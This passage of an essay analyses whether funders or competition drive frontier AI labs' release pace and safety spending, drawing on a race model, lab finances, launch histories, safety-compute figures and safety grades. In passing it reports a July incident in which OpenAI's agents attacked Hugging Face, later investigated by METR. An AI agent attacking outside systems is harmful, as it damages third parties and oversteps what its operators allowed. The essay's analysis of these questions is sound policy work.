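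A richer or more patient funder would help a lab slow down if it releases models quickly because of financial pressure. But if the cause is competition, changing one lab's funder would do little, and the leading labs would need a common agreement or law.

### A race with no funders in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition explanation mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

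A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose μ and e are both 1, and there are two labs, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lab cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5, so the lab gains 0.005. But the cut adds 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the lab wins, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither lab has a reason to change its safety level.

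If both had chosen a safety level of 0.6, winning would have been worth more, and each would have gained by cutting its safety. They therefore end up at 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Both would have done twice as well, on average, if they had agreed on complete safety.

The general formula for this case is safety = μ / (e × number of labs), up to a maximum of 1.

| Labs | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
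|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

*Calculated with μ at 1, when no lab knows anyone's capability.*

The race is more dangerous when labs know their capabilities. With two labs and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each lab knows its own capability, and stays at 67 percent if each also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, ranging from almost none if it is barely ahead to enough for complete safety if it is far ahead. Real labs are probably closest to the public case, since they can test each other's products on the day of release.

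The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, but real labs release new AI models every few months, and several labs can make money at once. Losing should therefore harm a lab less than the model's worst cases assume.

### Where a funder could enter the model

Nothing in the formula depends directly on who pays. The value of μ reflects the technology, meaning how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. The type of funder can matter only by changing what a lab stands to lose or how far ahead it looks. (The amount of money also matters, because it affects how many labs can join the race.)

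A lab that would go bankrupt if it fell behind has an e close to 1. Google DeepMind's should be lower, because its parent company would still have its advertising business. Amazon owns parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic and would profit whichever won, so its e is lower still. But Amazon can't make Anthropic equally indifferent to who wins, because its Anthropic shares don't carry ordinary voting rights.

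The published model has no time horizon. To add one, suppose the owners of both labs expect to sell their shares before all the damage from an accident arrives, so they count only half of it. With two labs and e at 1, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. An impatient funder could therefore make a race much worse, even if the competition stayed the same.

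### What a three-month delay would cost

Fixed bills are the most obvious way a lab's finances raise its stakes. By Tully's count, about 70 percent of the $630 billion of compute contracts in Anthropic's October filing is non-cancellable. The November amendment gives a broader total of $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

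That averages $17.7 billion a quarter in the first year and about $29 billion a quarter after that through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. The company says it must gain customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multiyear contracts with minimum payments.

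Suppose Anthropic delays its next model by three months and its sales stop growing during that time. If sales would otherwise have grown by 47 percent, as they did in the third quarter, the company loses about $8 billion in revenue.

The non-cancellable contracts account for little of the cost of the delay. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. If it could return the machines it didn't need, it would save about $1.2 billion, so the contracts raise the cost of the delay from about $6.8 billion to $8 billion. The $8 billion estimate may be too high, because the lab could use the spare machines to run more tests or train its next model.

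Anthropic can also afford the loss, which would use about 3 percent of the at least $240 billion it had after its November share sales. Even if Anthropic sold nothing for three months, its average compute bill for that period would use only about 7 percent of that money. A lab with the same contracts and $20 billion in the bank would have almost no money left after those three months.

More flexible contracts would help only with longer delays. If Anthropic gave SpaceX the required 90 days' notice on the first day of a three-month delay, it would still owe about $3.7 billion in rent.

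A lab can keep more freedom to delay a release by reserving less compute than it hopes to need. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. The third quarter of 2026 fits this account, since Anthropic had to rent expensive compute at short notice because it had committed to less in advance. But the company has since committed to much more compute.

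OpenAI is in a weaker position, with about $730 billion of computing contracts and much less cash. In a July presentation, it projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, with free cash flow of minus $278 billion over those years, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It had just over $50 billion of assets at the end of 2025, about half of it cash, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, a Chinese summary of leaked accounts. That cash and the whole $122 billion March round add up to about $147 billion, so by its own projections OpenAI will need roughly another $130 billion by 2030.

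If a three-month delay stopped OpenAI's growth, the company would lose about $5 billion in sales, less than Anthropic would. The larger cost might come at the next funding round. Raising $130 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion means selling 10.4 percent of the company. If the delay cut the valuation to $1.1 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell 11.8 percent to raise the same amount. Investors can therefore pressure OpenAI to release models sooner without asking it to.

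### Finance and safety in other industries

There are too few frontier labs for a good statistical study, but economists have measured how finance affects safety in other industries. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. A rise of 5 percentage points in operating margin was associated with roughly 5 percent fewer accidents the next year, and the link was strongest among smaller airlines. Bad management could explain part of this, since it can cause both losses and accidents.

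Debt seems to have a similar effect. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) studied US product recalls in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*. Companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, and their recalls were more serious. Here too, the causation could be reversed, because a company that makes bad products may lose money and have to borrow.

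Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) dealt with this problem better in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They used injury records from individual US workplaces and looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Injury rates fell when companies received extra cash and rose when cash ran short.

Pressure from shareholders can also be dangerous. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that in years when a company just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, about one in 24 workers was injured or fell ill because of work, compared with about one in 27 in other years. In those narrow-success years, companies also gave their employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily postpone.

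The effect was weaker where unions were strong, where insurance premiums rose more with injuries, and where companies did more business with the government. So shareholders' demands matter less when someone else can penalize a company for being careless.

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and studies show that the effect on safety depends heavily on who gets hurt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent after these firms bought US companies from public shareholders, possibly because managers no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts.

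*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for nursing homes. Homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, which would have made a simple comparison of death rates misleading, so the study used the distance between patients and nearby homes. Distance affects where people go but shouldn't otherwise affect their health. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, private equity ownership raised the chance of death by about 11 percent. Nurse staffing also fell.

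An injured worker costs an employer money through lost work and higher insurance premiums. A frail patient can't easily judge a nursing home or move to another one, and the government often pays the bill. This could explain why the same kind of owner improved safety for workers but worsened it for nursing home patients. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is more like the workplace case, while a model that helps someone attack strangers is more like the nursing home case, except that the victims never chose the lab.

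These studies suggest that a lab short of money would probably take more risks. None of them measured release dates, so they are weaker evidence about those. They also don't support a simple ranking of funders.

### Launches that were rushed

The best-known case of a funder releasing a model quickly is Microsoft's February 2023 launch of a new Bing, which used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days the chatbot had produced threats against users and a declaration of love for a New York Times reporter, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. OpenAI, which says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer, waited until March to release the model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about moving too fast.

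Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but in this case it acted mainly as Google's competitor. On launch day its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft was also highly profitable, so it didn't need income from the launch to cover its costs.

Google hurried too, though no outside funder was pushing it. It announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing launch and opened it to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees had found dangerous advice in Bard's answers, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment that found the product was not ready. Google said senior managers had reviewed the risks and approved a limited launch. Advertising paid for Bard, as it had for years of research that Google chose not to turn into a chatbot, but Google now had a rival.

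OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the safety evaluation into a week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. No published evidence connects the date to Microsoft or another investor.

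In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People who knew about the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Days later it revised its safety framework to say it might relax some requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

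SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI less than two weeks before the Financial Times report, so investors could have been privately pressing for growth. But SoftBank's known condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure rather than its release dates, and the new clause in the safety framework refers to other labs, not funders.

### Launches that were delayed

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it preferred to use the model for safety research. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed.

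Anthropic's own explanation mentions only other models, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 supports competition as the reason. But this doesn't rule out money, because Anthropic also lost a rich supporter that month. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had led Anthropic's largest funding round, went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019 because it worried about misuse. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI during the delay, which continued for more than three months afterward. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, the second time to run more safety tests. Neither delay cost much in sales, because GPT-2 wasn't a product and the later model was free to download. These delays are therefore weak evidence that a lab would delay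 a profitable model.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test, because the company could have sold the model widely. Instead, it limited access to selected organizations that would use the model to find and fix security flaws. These included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so several of Anthropic's main investors got the model without waiting. Anthropic's sales were also growing very quickly at the time, and a limited release saved scarce compute. The case shows that a rich lab can hold back a strong model, but not that its funders would have accepted a delay that cost them more.

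(The withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 aren't evidence about funders or rivals, since the government was behind both.)

Anthropic may soon face a harder test. It warns in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo, and this could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules required Anthropic to delay a valuable model, outsiders could see whether it was willing to wait.

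Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests that Anthropic might not wait long. By that account, Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Anthropic had more than $120 billion on hand when it wrote this. If a lab that rich still thinks it can't slow down alone, more patient funding probably won't change its mind.

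### How to tell the explanations apart

The known cases fit competition better than pressure from funders. But competition is also easier to observe, since journalists can see when two products come out in the same week, while a conversation between a chief executive and an investor may never become public. Better evidence would have to come from cases where either competition or funder pressure changed while the other stayed about the same.

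Anthropic's share sales offer one such comparison, because they roughly doubled its cash in a week without easing competition from OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic gave its testers noticeably more time with similar models in 2027, that would suggest a lack of money had been limiting testing time. The new shareholders complicate the comparison, because they could push for faster releases just as the extra cash makes delays easier to afford.

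Release dates could also help show whether rivals or shareholders set the pace. If rivals do, launches should cluster around other labs' announcements, as those of Bard and GPT-4o did. If shareholders do, more launches should come just before the end of a quarter, especially when sales are close to analysts' forecasts. This test would adapt Caskey and Ozel's method to AI, but it would need several years of financial results from listed labs.

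Contracts would be more direct evidence. A payment that depends on releasing a model by a certain date would clearly tie the funder to the decision. Payments that depend on revenue, like part of Google's promised investment in Anthropic, are weaker evidence because a lab can increase revenue without releasing anything new. Investors' messages to managers would be the most useful evidence, but they usually become public only in lawsuits.

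Even good evidence might not separate the two causes completely, because funders also create the competition. A young lab can't challenge the leaders until someone pays for its chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with e at 1, increasing the number of labs from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. An investor who backs a new lab can therefore make all the others hurry, including labs the investor has no stake in.

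## Whether the funder decides how much is spent on safety

A lab that refuses to delay a release can still spend heavily on safety, for example by hiring more testers and giving them more chips. A rich lab can do this without falling behind its rivals, so funding might affect a lab's safety spending more than its release dates. But no leading lab publishes a full account of its safety spending, and people disagree about what one should include.

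### How the definition changes the answer

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior. They presented it as safety research, but OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. An accountant could reasonably count the cost of such work as safety or product development. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit.

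Anthropic has published the most useful figure so far. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should know how labs divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own split. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

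OpenAI gave a different kind of figure in August, when it said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The table starts with Anthropic's 6 percent and shows how a broader definition could change that figure.

| What counts as safety | Safety compute | Total compute | Safety share |
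|---|---|---|---|
| Work that Anthropic classed as safety | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Plus monitoring that adds 20 percent | 26 | 120 | 22% |
| Plus a tenth of all other research, for work that also makes models more reliable | 35 | 120 | 30% |

*Research and development compute, with Anthropic's July total set at 100. Only the first row is Anthropic's estimate. The others are hypothetical, and the 6 percent may already include some monitoring.*

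The same lab could therefore truthfully report 6 percent or 30 percent, depending on the definition it uses. Comparing two labs is of little use unless both use the same definition.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter method in which each company would log every job its chips run and auditors would check how the company classified them. Dean and Larsen think this could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety.

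### Money, staff and papers

The published breakdowns of Anthropic's S-1 don't list safety separately, so we can only roughly estimate the dollar amount. Serving customers took about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If the rest went to research and development, and safety's July share held for the whole third quarter, Anthropic used a little over $400 million of compute on safety that quarter. That is about 2.5 percent of its operating costs and, at that rate, comes to $1.7 billion a year. The estimate leaves out staff pay and depends on data from barely a week.

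Estimates of staff are older. In 2025, Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, used a list of organizations to estimate that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Nolan, but there is no public count of how many of them work on safety.

Safety papers are easier to count than safety spending. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to sort research papers by topic and found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted only 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. But a lab may keep its most useful safety work private, and a cheap paper counts as much as one that took a year and thousands of chips.

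### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the work, called Superalignment, for four years.

Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, but "to date" made the promise much smaller. OpenAI later said that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. (The pledge may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

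OpenAI seems not to have provided even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20 percent. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August.

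Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor throughout, so a change of funder can't explain what happened. OpenAI's products needed more chips, and Sutskever, the pledge's most senior supporter, had lost influence after voting to fire Sam Altman. The pledge also had no outside auditor.

### Safety grades and funders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The table lists the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) beside each lab's main source of money.

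| Lab | Main funder | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, earlier investors | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Advertising | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Investors, some state-backed | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
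| xAI | SpaceX and its shareholders | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Investors | 0.33 | F | F |

*An A is worth 4 points. "Existential safety" covers plans for preventing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.*

The four labs that relied mainly on investors or customers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral) averaged 1.5. The five funded by another business averaged 1.1. This gap means little, because the first group includes both the best and the worst lab.

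Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions while advertising still paid for its models. Google also earns its income from advertising and scored much higher than Meta. xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the period in which SpaceX acquired it, but Elon Musk controlled it before and after.

The index has several limits. It grades practices rather than spending, and ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive lab may get a lower grade than its work deserves. The seven panelists also choose their own weights. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

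### Donors and governments outside the labs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the largest donor to AI safety research. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.

Open Philanthropy once tried to influence a lab directly. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. That was a large sum for OpenAI at the time, but within two years the company was raising money by the billion. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

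British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the leading labs' models. The institute has said its budget is £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic spends that much on compute for safety in less than three weeks. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants for independent work. The project had £27 million by early 2026, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

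The largest sums belong to organizations tied to the labs. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $190 billion at the valuation of the March 2026 funding round, assuming only that round has diluted it. In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it.

Anthropic gave its new Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, worth about $74 billion on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Employees have promised more shares to charity, and Anthropic matches their gifts. Anthropic says these gifts, together with the founders' pledges, will dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

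None of this money will necessarily go to safety. Anthropic suggests the fund might support traditional charities or give money directly to groups of people, perhaps workers who lose their jobs to AI. The founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund is not an independent funder.

### When safety money is lab stock

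The fund, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth $144 billion. Each $1 move in the share price changes their total value by about $1.6 billion.

Safety groups have an uncomfortable interest in a lab's success when their funder holds the lab's shares. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of a lab's shares and pays $5 million for an outside audit. If the audit finds a serious flaw and the shares fall by 5 percent, the foundation loses $500 million, a hundred times what it paid for the audit. The auditors would notice this even if no one threatened them.

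The foundation would gain from research that prevents accidents at the lab but lose from work that persuades governments to slow the whole industry, even if the world needed that work more. It would also have the least to spend after a disaster, when the lab's shares had collapsed and safety researchers most needed funding.

Selling the shares would solve most of the problem, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. The company also plans to let its board give the fund another 2 percent of its shares each time the company's value rises by half, which would tie the fund's growth to the company's.

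Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to press reports, he and Tuna moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025, partly to answer complaints about a conflict of interest. They no longer profit personally from those shares, but until the nonprofit sells them, its budget depends on their price.

### Who pays for embedded evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

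Anthropic wants evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how it divides its compute. That could eventually make safety spending comparable across labs.

Little public information exists about who pays. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from labs for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. If that policy still holds, donors pay METR's staff, while Anthropic provides the access and its own employees' time. Goodfire is a company whose investors include Anthropic, so OpenAI has given access to an evaluator that a rival partly owns.

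Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. US national banks pay for their federal examiners through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss them. A lab, however, can end a voluntary agreement with an evaluator. An evaluator funded by donors is less exposed to pressure from the lab, unless those donors' wealth is in the lab's shares.

### How much would be enough?

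The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, balances the pleasure people give up today against the value of the lives they might save. The result is:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here δ is the risk of extinction, *s* is the share of income spent on reducing that risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption.

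With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so the country should spend about that share of its GDP each year. Jones counts only people alive today.

In the fuller model, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million versions with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

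The baseline answer is inconsistent with the March 2025 draft's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one.

If we count all ten years of cost, the best level of spending in Jones's baseline falls to zero. It returns to about 8 percent of GDP if the starting risk is 5 percent, the lower of the two typical answers AI researchers gave in a survey Jones cites. The case for enormous spending therefore depends on a higher risk, or more effective research, than the baseline assumes. No one has good evidence on how much risk an extra billion dollars would remove.

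Gilson (2026) reports that 1 percent of US GDP, the minimum Jones recommends spending on safety, is more than $310 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $164 billion a year on operations at their latest quarterly rate, so they couldn't reach that minimum even if all of that money went to safety. Governments would have to pay, and Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips. Slowing AI down could also count as spending, because Jones's comparison with Covid treats lost economic output as a cost of saving lives.

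Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argues in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that current funding is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. But $310 billion is less than 200 times the rough $1.7 billion estimate for Anthropic alone. Correcting the ten-year problem in Jones's short formula lowers its answer to about 0.18 percent of GDP, or $56 billion, which is still more than 30 times the Anthropic estimate.

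A lab that does more safety research must also decide where to take the chips from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that must take the extra compute from its customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. If customers would gain a great deal from the new models, taking the compute from customers' current use does less harm. Otherwise, the lab should take some from research too.

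In one version of the model, shifting customers' compute to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't a forecast, but they show that a lab could improve safety without slowing its research if its customers accepted worse service.

### Have lenders, insurers or shareholders asked for more?

No lender is publicly known to have made a frontier lab spend more on safety. The known loan terms cover rent, guarantees and repayment.

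Insurers have little influence because they cover so little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, which is about what the company now spends in 28 hours. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company inspects AI agents before insuring them, but it mostly serves companies that build products on the labs' models.

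Shareholders have tried to influence how companies handle AI safety. In December 2023, a proposal that Microsoft report on AI misinformation won about a fifth of the shareholder vote, despite management's opposition. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI five months later, but it had promised that report to the White House before the vote. Similar proposals failed in 2024 at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold enough votes to make such proposals hard to pass.

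Some early investors in Anthropic cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded safety research for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. But the founders already wanted a lab that focused on safety, so these investors probably chose Anthropic for its priorities rather than changing them.

### Cash, leaders or the law

Spare cash doesn't explain much. Google, Meta and Alibaba all make large profits from other businesses, yet their scores range from 2.01 to 0.87. Anthropic had more than $120 billion on hand when it devoted about 6 percent of its research compute to safety. The company says it expects its figures would change if labs coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that competition limits its safety share more than its budget does.

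The largest recorded increase in safety spending came from OpenAI while it was losing billions of dollars. In August 2026, weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and announced its 20 percent monitoring overhead. The timing suggests that an embarrassing accident did more to raise safety spending than any funder had.

Regulation can make labs do a minimum of safety work. The Future of Life Institute found that five labs, including xAI, published or updated their safety frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. Many of these frameworks lack measurable limits or independent audits, and Mistral came last in the institute's safety index despite being based in the European Union. California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Tougher penalties might have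 more effect on safety spending.

Leadership is the explanation that best fits the differences between labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company has the best safety grades. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge failed as the people who supported it lost power. This explanation is hard to test, though, because outsiders often judge how much leaders care about safety by what their labs do.

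Good leaders haven't been enough to make labs keep expensive promises. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some cited competitors as a reason. The four labs have different leaders and very different funders, but they all compete with one another.
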